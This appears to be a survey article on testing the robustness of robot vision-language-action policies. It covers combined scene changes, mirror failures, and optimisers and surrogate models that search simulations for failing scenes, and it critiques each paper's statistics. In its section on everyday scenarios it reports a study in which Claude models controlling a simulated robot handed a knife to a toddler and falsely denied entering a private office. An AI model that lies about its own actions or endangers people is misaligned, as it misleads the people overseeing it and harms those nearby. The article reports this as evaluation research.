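Someone may move both the lamp and the bowl, and the combined effect can't simply be calculated from tests of each change alone. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. If the changes acted independently, their effects would multiply, so two changes that each halved the success rate would together leave a quarter of it. The measured success rates were consistently lower than multiplication predicts.

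In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended this to twelve policies and three chosen combinations of changes. They sort changes into three categories: what the robot sees, how the scene is arranged and how the arm carries out commands. The average robustness score was 16.5 when all the changes came from one category and 2.9 when they came from all three. Xiao and colleagues picked these combinations after measuring the policies' sensitivity to each change separately, so their test is partway between a fixed set and a search.

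They also screened the individual settings, keeping only those that visibly or measurably altered what they were meant to, left the simulation stable and the task executable, and kept the instruction and goal valid. This guards against the most obvious kind of unfair scene.

Training on single changes seems to prepare a policy only partly for combinations of changes. Fine-tuning π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data, in which one thing changes at a time, raised its score on one combination by 10.9 points. Fine-tuning it on fewer rollouts, which the researchers chose using their own test results, raised the score by 31.8 points.

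VLA-GAUGE also tests policies on unfamiliar tasks. SimpleVLA-RL, which has a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, scored 8.0% on this test, and the average for all twelve policies was 22.3%. The comparison has little bearing on crash-testing, because a policy that can't do a new task may still be dependable at its old ones.

### A failure nobody had listed

Designers, like the people who choose a search's parameters, can only include changes they have thought of. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested reflective surfaces, which earlier robustness benchmarks had left out. They added one or two upright mirrors, or a reflective tabletop, to eight tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark.

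The five policies tested include GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that operates the robot through a set of motion tools. Success rates ranged from 61% to 73% without mirrors. They fell by an average of 10.8 percentage points across the three mirror conditions for Astra, and by 41 to 57 points for the other four policies. Some robots appeared to reach for the reflection, and others misjudged where the real object was. In three grasping tasks on the reflective tabletop, the success rate of a policy called VPP2 fell from 97.8% to 4.4%, and in 95.6% of those rollouts the gripper closed and lifted with nothing in it.

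An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the researchers repeated those tests on two policies with plain panels of the same size in the same places. They emphasise that many failures occurred only with the mirror and without the robot touching the panel. Their paired counts also imply that the plain panels did much of the damage, as the figures for the policy WALL-OSS show:

| Condition | Plain panel | Mirror |
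|---|---|---|
| One panel | about 26% | 21.7% |
| Two panels | about 34% | 15.0% |

WALL-OSS succeeded in 67.5% of rollouts with neither mirrors nor panels. Reflections clearly lowered success when there were two mirrors. With one mirror, most of the drop came from placing an unfamiliar panel beside the workspace, whether or not it was reflective. The reflective tabletop avoids this problem because it adds no obstacle, but the researchers did not test a new, non-reflective tabletop for comparison, so the change of material may explain part of the effect.

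The drop also appeared on a physical robot, a Franka arm. Over 40 trials per condition, π0.5 succeeded 77.5% of the time without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a reflective tabletop. In the block-stacking task, it succeeded in eight of ten trials without a mirror and in none on the reflective tabletop.

A search like Zhao and colleagues' could not have found this, because no combination of values for its 25 parameters puts a mirror in the scene. Running more rollouts without finding a failure would not show how the policy behaves around mirrors.

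Once someone has thought of adding a mirror, its position and angle are easy to parameterize, and a search would probably find worse placements than the three that Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose. The two methods work best when people first try odd changes by hand to discover which dimensions matter, and a search then explores those dimensions.

### Everyday scenarios for general models

Hand-built scenarios can also expose failures that LIBERO's success check would never record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a December study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested the company's five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. Each model faced each situation once as a written hypothetical and once while controlling a simulated robot. Claude models are general-purpose systems that take in text and images, and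 they were not built specifically for robots.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better perception might prevent some of the knife incidents, but it might not stop a model from denying something it already suspects.

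Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in the real world. For Haiku 5.5 in the simulated knife scenario, the 95% Wilson interval is 22% to 40%. Estimating the risk in a household would also require knowing how often a robot there would face a similar situation, which the experiments did not measure.

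## Optimisers that search for failing scenes in simulation

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR apply the same changes to every policy. An optimiser uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose new scenes, so its tests concentrate on the weaknesses of the policy being tested. The optimiser needs a score to maximise, and a poorly chosen score can make it little better than random sampling.

### An early comparison with random search

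*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) compared a genetic algorithm with random search on two simulated arms that move cardboard boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. A vision network estimated each box's centre and angle from an overhead image, and a conventional controller planned the motion, so the paper's method, MARTENS, did not test a VLA.

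The search could change ten numbers: the position and angle of each of three boxes, and the brightness of the light. The genetic algorithm started with 40 random scenes. It favoured high-scoring scenes as parents, and made new scenes by joining the first part of one parent's numbers to the last part of another's, or by changing some numbers at random. Each method ran five times on each robot, with 220 tests per run. A test took around five minutes, so a run lasted 17 to 19 hours.

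On the robot with a suction gripper, the genetic algorithm found 794 failures and random search found 532. On the robot with a two-fingered gripper, the counts were 34 and 27. Humeniuk and colleagues summarise this as 25% to 50% more failures, but the 25% is weak evidence that the genetic algorithm is better. With about 1,100 tests per method, a gap of seven or more failures would occur about one time in three if the two methods were equally good.

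The score probably explains the difference between the robots. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from an easy one, so it gives an optimiser little guidance. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore scored each scene by the vision network's error in position and angle. On the suction robot, 97% of the failures involved such errors. On the two-fingered robot, the score had little to do with dropping boxes. About two-thirds of its failures happened even though the network had located the boxes accurately enough, for example because the open gripper bumped into a neighbouring box. The genetic algorithm was very good at increasing the score, but it also raised the number of tests in which the network made a large error and the robot still succeeded, from 33 to 112.

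About half of the random tests on the suction robot also failed, so random testing was enough to show that something was wrong. Fine-tuning the vision networks on images from the failed and nearly failed tests repaired more than 99% of those tests. However, the researchers replayed the same scenes that had supplied the training images, so the figure doesn't show how the networks would perform in new scenes.

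### CMA-ES step by step

The newer searches mostly use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general-purpose optimiser that needs only a score for each scene. It works in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of scenes from a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of possibilities. The cloud usually starts centred on the default scene.
2. Run the policy in each scene and give higher scores to worse failures.
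3. Rank the scenes by score and move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Stretch the cloud in the directions that led to high scores, and let it shrink in the others.
5. Widen the whole cloud if its centre keeps moving the same way, or narrow it if the centre goes back and forth. Then draw the next batch.

If m is the centre, C is the matrix that describes the cloud's shape, and the best scenes θᵢ have weights wᵢ that add up to one, a simplified version of the third and fourth steps is:

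- new centre: m′ = Σ wᵢθᵢ
- new shape: C′ = (1 − c)C + c Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − m)(θᵢ − m)ᵀ

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the shape changes.

Suppose a search can move a bowl to the left, measured in centimetres, and lower a lamp, measured in tens of centimetres. The cloud starts at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of one unit in each direction. The search tests four scenes, with four rollouts in each:

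| Scene | Bowl moved left | Lamp lowered | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| D | 1 | −1 | 0 of 4 |

If the search keeps A and B with equal weights, the new centre is (1.5, 1.5). With c = 0.5, the new cloud has a standard deviation of 1.66 units along the diagonal where the bowl moves left as the lamp comes down, and 0.87 units across it. The next batch will therefore mostly test the two changes together. A real search uses larger batches and a smaller c, so one lucky batch doesn't distort the cloud.

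CMA-ES has trouble when many scores are equal. If the policy succeeds in every scene in the batch, the ranking is arbitrary and the sampling distribution drifts. High dimensions are also difficult. The covariance matrix C has three separate entries with two scene parameters and 325 with 25, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred scenes. A short search therefore probably benefits more from moving the distribution's centre than from learning its shape.

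### Eva-VLA and the search for worst-case conditions

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, applied CMA-ES to VLAs on LIBERO, with a separate search for each of three kinds of change:

- Object rotation has three angles. In the paper's first version, objects could turn only about the vertical axis, by up to 90° either way, so that they stayed flat on the table.
- Lighting has up to four parameters: the two coordinates of a bright spot, its radius and its intensity.
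- Patch placement has two coordinates, which fix where an ordinary picture such as a barcode or QR code appears on the tabletop. The search moves the picture without redesigning it.

Each generation tests ten candidates and takes roughly 1.5 to 5 minutes, so a full search of 50 generations takes about 75 to 250 minutes.

The optimiser scores each altered scene by how much the policy's actions differ in direction from its actions in the ordinary scene, rather than by whether the task fails. The score is −Σ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the action vectors at step i in the two scenes. This gives a graded score even when every rollout succeeds, but it can mislead the search. A policy that correctly turns the gripper to match a box rotated by 40° will also score highly. The search can also miss a reach that fails by stopping a centimetre short, because its actions point almost exactly the right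 way. Liu, Long and colleagues measure task failure afterwards, so their final figures don't depend on this score being a good one.

On LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA failed in 97.8% of rollouts with optimised rotations, 88.8% with optimised lighting and 90.2% with optimised patches, an average of about 92%. It already failed on 46.3% of the same tasks in unchanged scenes. Random versions of the three changes raised the average failure rate by roughly 17 percentage points, to about 63%, and optimising them added another 29.

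The search's effect is easier to see in stronger policies. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. Where two figures appear, the first is for random changes and the second is for optimised ones.

| Policy | Unchanged scenes | Object rotation | Lighting | Patch placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% → 83% | 38% → 63% | 33% → 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% → 68% | 26% → 48% | 21% → 56% |
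| UniVLA | 7.3% | 50% → 88% | 13% → 35% | 14% → 64% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35% → 86% | 5% → 12% | 12% → 46% |

Changes in lighting had little effect on π0.5, even when an optimiser searched for lighting that would make it fail. Moving a printed picture around the table caused many more failures, most of which random testing would have missed. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policy's failure rate rose from 17% with the picture placed at random to 75% when the optimiser chose its position.

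The rotation figures for LIBERO-Spatial are harder to interpret. π0.5 failed in 18% of rollouts with random rotations and 98% with optimised ones, but the target object is always a bowl, and a round bowl looks almost the same after turning about its vertical axis. Rotating another object may have caused the failures. If the search tilted the bowl, the scene may have become harder for any controller, and the failures would be weaker evidence of a flaw in the policy.

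Liu, Long and colleagues then retrained π0.5 on scenes that the searches had found. Its failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% under optimised rotations, from 45.5% to 24.3% with patches and from 12.3% to 6.3% under altered lighting. In unchanged scenes it rose from 4% to 5%. These gains are useful, but the retrained policy still fails in more than half of the rotated scenes. The gains are most meaningful if the optimiser searched again after retraining, because scenes tailored to the old policy's weaknesses may not expose the new policy's. The researchers also produced example failures on a physical arm with each kind of change.

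### How Q-DEG scores a scene

Like RADIUM, quality-diversity search looks for varied failures rather than only the worst one. It divides the possible scenes into cells and tries to find a scene with a high failure rate in each one. Zhao and colleagues developed a version for VLAs called Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation). Q-DIG applies the same idea to instructions.

Q-DEG uses CMA-ES to propose batches of eight scenes, each described by the 25 camera, lamp, colour and object parameters. The repair step moves objects where necessary so that the instruction matches the scene again, and the policy then attempts each scene four times.

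The researchers use the policy's activations (internal numerical values) to decide which scenes count as different. At the start of each rollout, they record the activations in the last layer before the policy outputs its actions. They average these over the four rollouts and compress the result from between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the policy, to two. These two numbers give the scene's position on a 100 × 100 grid, called the archive.

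The grid therefore groups scenes by the activations they produce in the policy before the robot moves. A red table and a blue table fall in the same cell if they produce nearly the same activations. The compression keeps only about half of the variation in the activations, so scenes with quite different activations can also share a cell. Q-DEG needs no gradients, but it isn't strictly a black-box search, because it needs the policy's activations as well as the images it receives and the actions it outputs.

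Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero and rises as the search finds failures there. A scene's score is its failure rate over the four rollouts, minus the cell's threshold, minus the squared size of any repair. If all four rollouts fail, Q-DEG sets the failure rate to zero.

Suppose a proposed scene puts the bowl too far from the plate, and the repair step moves it back by 10 cm. With coordinates in metres, the repair costs 0.1² = 0.01. The policy fails three times out of four, and the scene falls in a cell whose threshold is already 0.20:

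- The score is 0.75 − 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.54.
- The threshold moves a tenth of the way towards the new failure rate, to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.255.
- A second scene in the same cell with the same failure rate and no repair would score 0.75 − 0.255 = 0.495.
- A scene in an empty cell in which the policy fails only twice would score 0.50, just ahead of that second scene.

If all four rollouts had failed in the original scene, its score would have been 0 − 0.20 − 0.01 = −0.21 and the threshold would have stayed at 0.20.

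The pressure towards variety builds slowly. If scenes with a 75% failure rate keep landing in an initially empty cell, it takes seven of them to raise its threshold above half that value. The archive has 10,000 cells and the main experiments cover only 800 scenes, so at least 92% of the cells stay empty. Small thresholds can still matter a good deal, because CMA-ES ranks scenes and four rollouts per scene produce many ties. Among scenes with three failures each, the one in the least-explored cell ranks first.

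When no scene in a batch has a positive score, Q-DEG picks an occupied cell at random and restarts CMA-ES from the worst scene in it. A plain optimiser that gets stuck has no stored scenes to return to.

### What happens to scenes that always fail

Zhao and colleagues give scenes with four failures a score of zero because they want scenes near the limit of the policy's ability and need at least one successful rollout from each scene as training data. One success also proves that the scene is solvable.

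The rule's drawback is that it steers the search away from some of the worst scenes, because it records a failure rate of 0 instead of 1 when all four rollouts fail. If the policy's true failure probability in a scene is p, all four rollouts fail with probability p⁴, so the average recorded rate is p − p⁴.

| True failure probability | Chance that all four rollouts fail | Average recorded failure rate |
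|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 63% | 16% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 41% | 0.39 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 96% | 0.03 |

Before the thresholds are applied, the search therefore favours scenes in which the policy fails about 63% of the time. It gives a scene with a 90% failure probability about the same average score as one with 25%, and it nearly always ignores a scene in which the policy is almost certain to fail. Running each scene 20 times would raise the favoured failure rate to about 85%, but the same budget would then cover only 160 scenes.

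Many of the discarded scenes may be impossible, and discarding those loses nothing, but the researchers' own test with uniform sampling suggests that some are solvable. On average, π0.5 had at least one success and one failure in 179 of 800 uniformly drawn scenes, so at least 22% of them were solvable. π0-FAST failed so consistently across the same range that it had no such mixed results, so it must have failed all four attempts in many scenes that another policy could solve. Those are among the most useful failures a tester could find, but Q-DEG's rule treats them the same as scenes with no failures.

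A tester could instead keep scenes with four failures in a separate list and have a person or another controller attempt them. These scenes would still be useless for this kind of fine-tuning, but the crash test would no longer omit them.

### Comparison with random sampling and plain CMA-ES

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing scenes for 3,200 rollouts on each of π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Random sampling drew scenes from a fixed Gaussian around the default. Plain CMA-ES adapted the Gaussian to increase the failure rate. Q-DEG did the same but added the archive and thresholds. All three used the repair step. The researchers counted mixed scenes, whose four rollouts included at least one success and one failure.

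Every method found hundreds of mixed scenes, although all three policies are nearly perfect on ordinary LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Plain CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but fewer for π0.5, the policy that was hardest to break. Q-DEG's advantage on π0.5 makes sense if bad scenes for a strong policy are scattered, since an optimiser that converges on the first group it finds will miss the others.

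The number of mixed scenes somewhat overstates the search's success, because some of them are ordinary scenes with an unlucky rollout. π0-FAST fails in 3.2% of default rollouts, and if it failed at that same rate in all 800 scenes, about 98 would still be mixed. For π0.5, which fails in 1.6% of default rollouts, the figure is about 50.

Q-DEG's scenes were also more varied than the other methods' for all three policies. The researchers measured variety by using DINOv2, a separate image network, to compare the first camera images of each pair of scenes. This was sensible because Q-DEG would have had a built-in advantage on a measure based on the policy's own activations. However, two images can differ greatly because of the table's colour even when the robot makes the same mistake in both scenes.

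The random baseline probably varied the scenes too little. Its standard deviation was 0.02 for every parameter, which is 2 cm for an object's position if the coordinates are in metres, and a barely visible change for a colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Uniform sampling varied the scenes too much. A random sampler with a spread between those two might have done much better than either, and without it we can't tell how much of Q-DEG's advantage came from learning where to search.

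### Fine-tuning on the policy's own successes

Q-DEG saves the shortest successful rollout from each mixed scene and fine-tunes the policy to imitate these rollouts. The researchers add 10% of the original training data so that the policy doesn't forget ordinary tasks. The method needs no new human demonstrations, but the policy can learn only from scenes where it has succeeded at least once.

Zhao and colleagues held out a fifth of each method's mixed scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes.

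| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default LIBERO-Spatial | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| From random sampling | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| From plain CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

π0.5 had the largest gain, 43.8 points, on scenes from the same search that supplied the training data, but it gained only three points on scenes from plain CMA-ES. OpenVLA-OFT gives the best evidence that the benefit carries over to other scenes, since it gained 22 to 30 points on each of the three altered sets. π0-FAST barely improved on the Q-DEG scenes.

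All three policies became worse at the default tasks. π0-FAST's failure rate on them rose from 3.2% to 10.4%, and π0.5's from 1.6% to 4.4%. Zhao and colleagues call this drop in performance minor and consider the gains well worth it, but the original policies would be the better choice for a robot working in a kitchen that looks like the default scene.

Fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes gave the highest average success rate over the four test sets. For OpenVLA-OFT, the average was 79.2% with Q-DEG, 70.1% with random sampling and 64.8% with plain CMA-ES. For π0.5, the gap between Q-DEG and plain CMA-ES was less than two points (80.9% and 79.1%). For π0-FAST, Q-DEG raised the average from the original policy's 52.2% to 56.1%, while random sampling and plain CMA-ES both lowered it. Default tasks make up a quarter of each average and altered scenes three-quarters, so the averages are not estimates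 of success in any real workplace.

Uniform sampling did surprisingly well for π0.5, even though it uses no optimiser. Fine-tuning on its mixed scenes gave success rates of 94.0% on the default tasks, 76.8% on the random set, 60.2% on the CMA-ES set and 71.7% on Q-DEG's set. The average was 75.7%, about five points below Q-DEG's. Zhao and colleagues describe uniform sampling as only comparable to their random baseline on π0.5, but that baseline averaged 68.7%. For a strong policy, much of the improvement may come from training on a wider range of scenes. Uniform sampling yielded only about 29 mixed scenes for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST, so it isn't a practical substitute for an optimiser when the policy is weaker.

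### Trials on a physical arm

For the physical trials, the researchers built simulated copies of two tasks in which a Kinova JACO arm had to grab either a bowl at the centre of the table or the bowl next to a plate. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations per task, ran each search with a budget of 832 rollouts, and fine-tuned again on the successes. They gave the comparison policy the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so a difference in training length can't explain the results.

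Each policy had 20 trials per task. A trial succeeded if the robot placed its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, which is easier than lifting the bowl and putting it somewhere. Zhao and colleagues report that the Q-DEG version reached the target more consistently than the other three. In the second task, the comparison policy often went to an empty part of the table above and to the right of the bowl. The policy fine-tuned on scenes from plain CMA-ES often ended up below and to the right of the bowl. Both patterns resemble the misdirected reaches in LIBERO-PRO, in which a policy goes to a familiar place instead of the object.

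With only 20 trials per policy and task, chance could account for fairly large differences. The trials also tested the repair more than the crash test. They suggest that practice in varied simulated scenes helped a policy trained only on simulated demonstrations work on a real arm, but they don't show that a scene where the policy fails in simulation would also make it fail on the physical robot. To test that, the researchers would have had to rebuild some of the failing scenes on the table.

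### Overlap between the searches

Zhao and colleagues say they chose their baselines because of a lack of earlier work that tested VLAs by changing simulator parameters. They overlook Eva-VLA, which had already used CMA-ES on LIBERO to search over object rotations and the position of a picture in the table's texture. Its lighting search is a less certain precedent. The first version of the paper gives the light's radius in pixels, so the light may have been a bright spot added to the camera image rather than a lamp in the simulated room.

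*ROBOGATE* (2026), which also appeared before Q-DEG, describes an adaptive search for failures of manipulation policies. Its eight parameters include friction, mass and an off-centre weight, which a camera can't detect directly. All 25 of Q-DEG's parameters change the camera image, and none makes a bowl heavier or more slippery. Physical parameters need careful limits. *ROBOGATE* allows a mass of 2 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.05. With both, a two-fingered gripper has to squeeze with about 200 newtons to hold the object by friction alone. Many tabletop grippers can't do that, so a search could easily record a hardware limit as a fault in the policy.

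Q-DEG goes beyond Eva-VLA by changing all its parameters together, instead of searching one kind of change at a time. It returns a varied collection of scenes, while Eva-VLA concentrates on the worst conditions it can find. Q-DEG also checks that the policy can sometimes succeed in each scene it counts.

Neither paper compares the two methods directly. Both tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, but their results aren't comparable. Eva-VLA's 98% for π0.5 is a failure rate under optimised rotations, which Q-DEG doesn't search, and a scene in which the policy always failed would add nothing to Q-DEG's total. The plain CMA-ES baseline can't substitute for Eva-VLA either, because it uses different scene parameters and scores task failures, whereas Eva-VLA scores changes in the policy's actions. A fair comparison would give both methods the same policy, scene parameters and number of rollouts,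 then rerun the policy in every scene they found.

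## Predicting and mapping the regions where a policy fails

CMA-ES summarises the results of earlier rollouts in the centre, shape and width of its sampling distribution. A search can instead keep every result and use them to fit a *surrogate model*, which predicts the untested scenes where the policy is likely to fail. A prediction takes almost no time and a rollout takes many seconds, so the search can screen many candidate scenes and run rollouts only in the most promising ones.

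Testers use these methods either to collect more failures or to map where the policy fails. Testers who want more failures should keep returning to the regions where the policy fails, but mapping also requires testing the regions where it seems to work.

### Random scenes as a baseline

Any guided search has to beat random testing. The best-known random tester for VLAs is *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't use the results of earlier tests. It picks target objects at random and checks them against a handmade list of impossible pairs, such as an apple that has to go inside a Coke can. It places the objects at random positions at least 15 cm apart, and can also add irrelevant objects, change the brightness or move the camera.

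The researchers generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and used them to test seven now old VLAs (several versions of RT-1 and Octo, plus OpenVLA). With 1,000 scenes per task, the average success rate was 12.8% for picking up an object, 6.0% for moving one object next to another, 1.2% for putting one on top of another and 0.5% for putting one inside another. Random testing was therefore enough to find failures in these policies, and a guided search with a 90% failure rate on the same tasks may have added very little.

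Wang and colleagues then took the 1,434 cases in which a policy had succeeded and reran each one with the lighting changed or the camera moved. About 61% still succeeded when the lighting was up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, but only 34% did when the camera moved. LIBERO-Plus later also found that moving the camera reduced success more than changing the lighting. Part of each drop may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers had selected each case after a single successful run.

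Wang and colleagues also measured *trajectory coverage*, the share of table areas in which the target object has started at least once. It was about 10% after 10 scenes, 62% to 66% after 100 and 100% after 1,000. Random placement in 100 equal cells would produce almost exactly the same figures (9.6%, 63.4% and nearly 100%). They take full coverage as a sign that they had run enough tests, but it means only about ten tests per cell, each with different objects and surroundings.

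### Spreading tests out and learning from them

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive random testing with a surrogate model that predicts failure from the object's type, position and orientation. Adaptive random testing spreads tests out by generating a set of random candidate scenes at each step and running the one that is farthest from its nearest already tested scene.

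The search first spreads its tests out. Once the results include at least one success and one failure, it trains the surrogate, then retrains it after every further rollout. For the surrogate, Kanwal and colleagues tried a decision tree, which splits scenes into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest, which averages 150 such trees.

They also tried two ways of combining prediction with distance. In the simpler one, the search sorts the candidates from most to least distant and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. The other gives each candidate a score:

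score = α × (predicted failure probability) + (1 − α) × (distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

The weight α is i/N at test i of N, up to a maximum of 0.85, so the search gradually shifts from exploring to collecting failures. Suppose one candidate puts an apple close to an earlier failure, with a predicted failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1. Another puts a spoon in an untested corner, with a probability of 0.5 and a distance of 0.8. The scores depend on how far the search has got:

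| Stage of a 200-test search | α | Apple near an earlier failure | Spoon in an untested corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 40 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Test 170 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The search would therefore run the spoon scene early on and the apple scene near the end.

Kanwal and colleagues tested the policies OpenVLA, π0, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1 on one task, picking up one of seven objects in the SimplerEnv simulator. Each method had 200 tests per run, and they repeated every run ten times. The table gives median search failure rates.

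| Policy | Random | Spread out only | Best guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

The largest gain, given in the abstract as "+29.7 %", is the difference in percentage points between 35.6% and 65.3% for GR00T-N1.6. The search found 83% more failures, or about 131 per run instead of 71.

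The abstract also describes this as a drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. That's misleading, because only the choice of scenes changed between the two tests, not the policy. Someone who places objects at random within these limits should still expect the policy to succeed about 64% of the time.

Picking the best of four guided methods for each policy inflates the results a little but can't explain them. Even the worst of the four beat random testing by 11 to 27 points on every policy except OpenVLA, whose failure rate under random testing was already near the maximum.

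Spreading the tests out added at most 1.5 points on its own. Evenly spread and random tests both sample the whole table, so they should find about the same average failure rate. Spreading helps most when failures are so rare that a tester may not find any, but these policies failed in at least a third of random scenes.

It is less clear how much the surrogate learned about position. Its input also includes which object is on the table, so if GR00T-N1.6 usually drops the spoon, the search can find more failures simply by choosing the spoon more often. There is some sign of this, since the method that found the most failures in GR00T-N1.6 found at least one failure for only 84.8% of objects, compared with 95.7% for random testing. The weighted score found failures for 97.1% of objects, and its failure rate was only 2.5 points lower than that method's, so it seems the better choice. A tester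 who only wanted to know which objects cause failures could run 200 random tests, nearly 30 per object, and count the failures for each.

The extra failures were also only slightly more varied in position. For GR00T-N1.6, the number of failures nearly doubled, but the share of table areas with a failure rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. Most of the extra failures must have been in areas where random testing also finds some.

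### Using the training data to choose tests

A surrogate of this kind can't predict failures until the policy has failed at least once. In *VLAMotor*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) choose tests before running any by comparing each candidate scene with the policy's training data. They reason that a policy is more likely to fail where it has had little relevant training. The method needs both the training set and the policy's internal activations, so it isn't a black-box search.

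The method works as follows:

1. VLATest generates a large pool of random candidate scenes.
2. For each candidate, the method records the activations just before the policy outputs its action, and finds the training examples with the most similar activations.
3. It compares the policy's action with the actions in those examples, giving more weight to closer examples. The less they support the policy's action, the higher the candidate's uncertainty score.
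4. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates, up to the test budget, and removes ones whose activations are nearly the same. It fills the gaps from the rest of the pool.

Suppose the policy would move left in a candidate scene. The three nearest training examples are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their actions are right, left and right. Each example's weight is exp(−d/τ), where d is its distance and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With τ = 0.1, the three examples have 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the total weight, so "right" has 75.5% and "left" has 24.5%. For policies that choose among separate actions, the uncertainty score is the weight of the highest-weighted alternative divided by the weight of the policy's own choice, here 75.5/24.5 = 3.1. If the policy had chosen right, the score would have been 0.3.

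This score shows whether the actions in the nearest training examples differ from the policy's action, however near or far those examples are. Liao and colleagues describe it as a measure of distance from the training data, but the formula doesn't quite measure that. If all three examples were 0.5 further away, every weight would shrink by the same factor, leaving the percentages and the score unchanged. A scene unlike anything in the training data could score low if the actions in its nearest examples happened to match the policy's.

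### Reading the 92% failure rate

Liao and colleagues ran 100 selected tests for each combination of four tasks and three policies. The policies failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests, or 92.3%. RT-1-X failed 362 of its 400 tests, OpenVLA failed 361, and π0.5 failed 385.

VLAMotor deliberately selects scenes in which the policies are predicted to fail, so the remaining 7.7% is not their success rate. The 92.3% does not show that the method selects these scenes well, because the policies also fail in most random scenes. On the same four tasks, Wang and colleagues' random scenes gave average failure rates of 93% for RT-1-X and about 95% for OpenVLA, both higher than the roughly 90% that VLAMotor's selected scenes produced for each policy.

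The two groups' set-ups must have differed in some way, so the fair comparison is the one that Liao and colleagues ran themselves. They gave VLAMotor and VLATest 800 tests each on RT-1 and OpenVLA:

| Method | Failures | Failure rate | Trajectory coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLATest (random) | 669 of 800 | 83.6% | 63.8% |
| VLAMotor (selected) | 723 of 800 | 90.4% | 82.7% |

Selection added 54 failures, a gain of just under seven points, which is too large to be chance but is only a small part of the headline figure. The increase in coverage is more impressive. VLATest's 63.8% coverage is what 100 random placements in 100 cells should give, so removing near-duplicates seems to have spread the tests more widely, even though the method compares activations rather than positions on the table.

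VLATest doesn't support π0.5, so the most capable of the three policies has no random baseline. π0.5's 96% failure rate could be due to good test selection, or it could mean that the policy rarely works in this simulator.

VLAMotor also tries to repair the failures. A general-purpose vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, reviews each failed rollout and builds a plan from 16 ready-made skills, such as finding the object again, changing the gripper's width or retrying the grasp. If the plan completes the task in simulation, VLAMotor uses the recording as training data. A successful repair also shows that the scene was solvable.

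After fine-tuning on these recordings, the three policies passed 683 of 1,200 new tests, compared with 92 of the original 1,200. Liao and colleagues also built 80 newly generated scenes around a physical Franka arm. The original π0.5 failed in all 80, and the fine-tuned version succeeded in 46, or 57.5% (95% Wilson interval 47% to 68%). The improvement is clearly real, but the original policy's 80 failures are weak evidence that these scenes are especially hard for it. A policy that didn't work on this arm in any scene would also have failed all 80, and only trials in ordinary scenes could rule that out.

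### An irrelevant object in the wrong place

Failure maps are easiest to draw and read when little in the scene changes. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) change only the position of a single distractor, an object irrelevant to the task. The target, the instruction, the robot's starting pose and the camera stay the same, so the policy should ignore the change. They define a positional blind spot as a connected region where placing the distractor makes failure substantially more likely than the workspace average.

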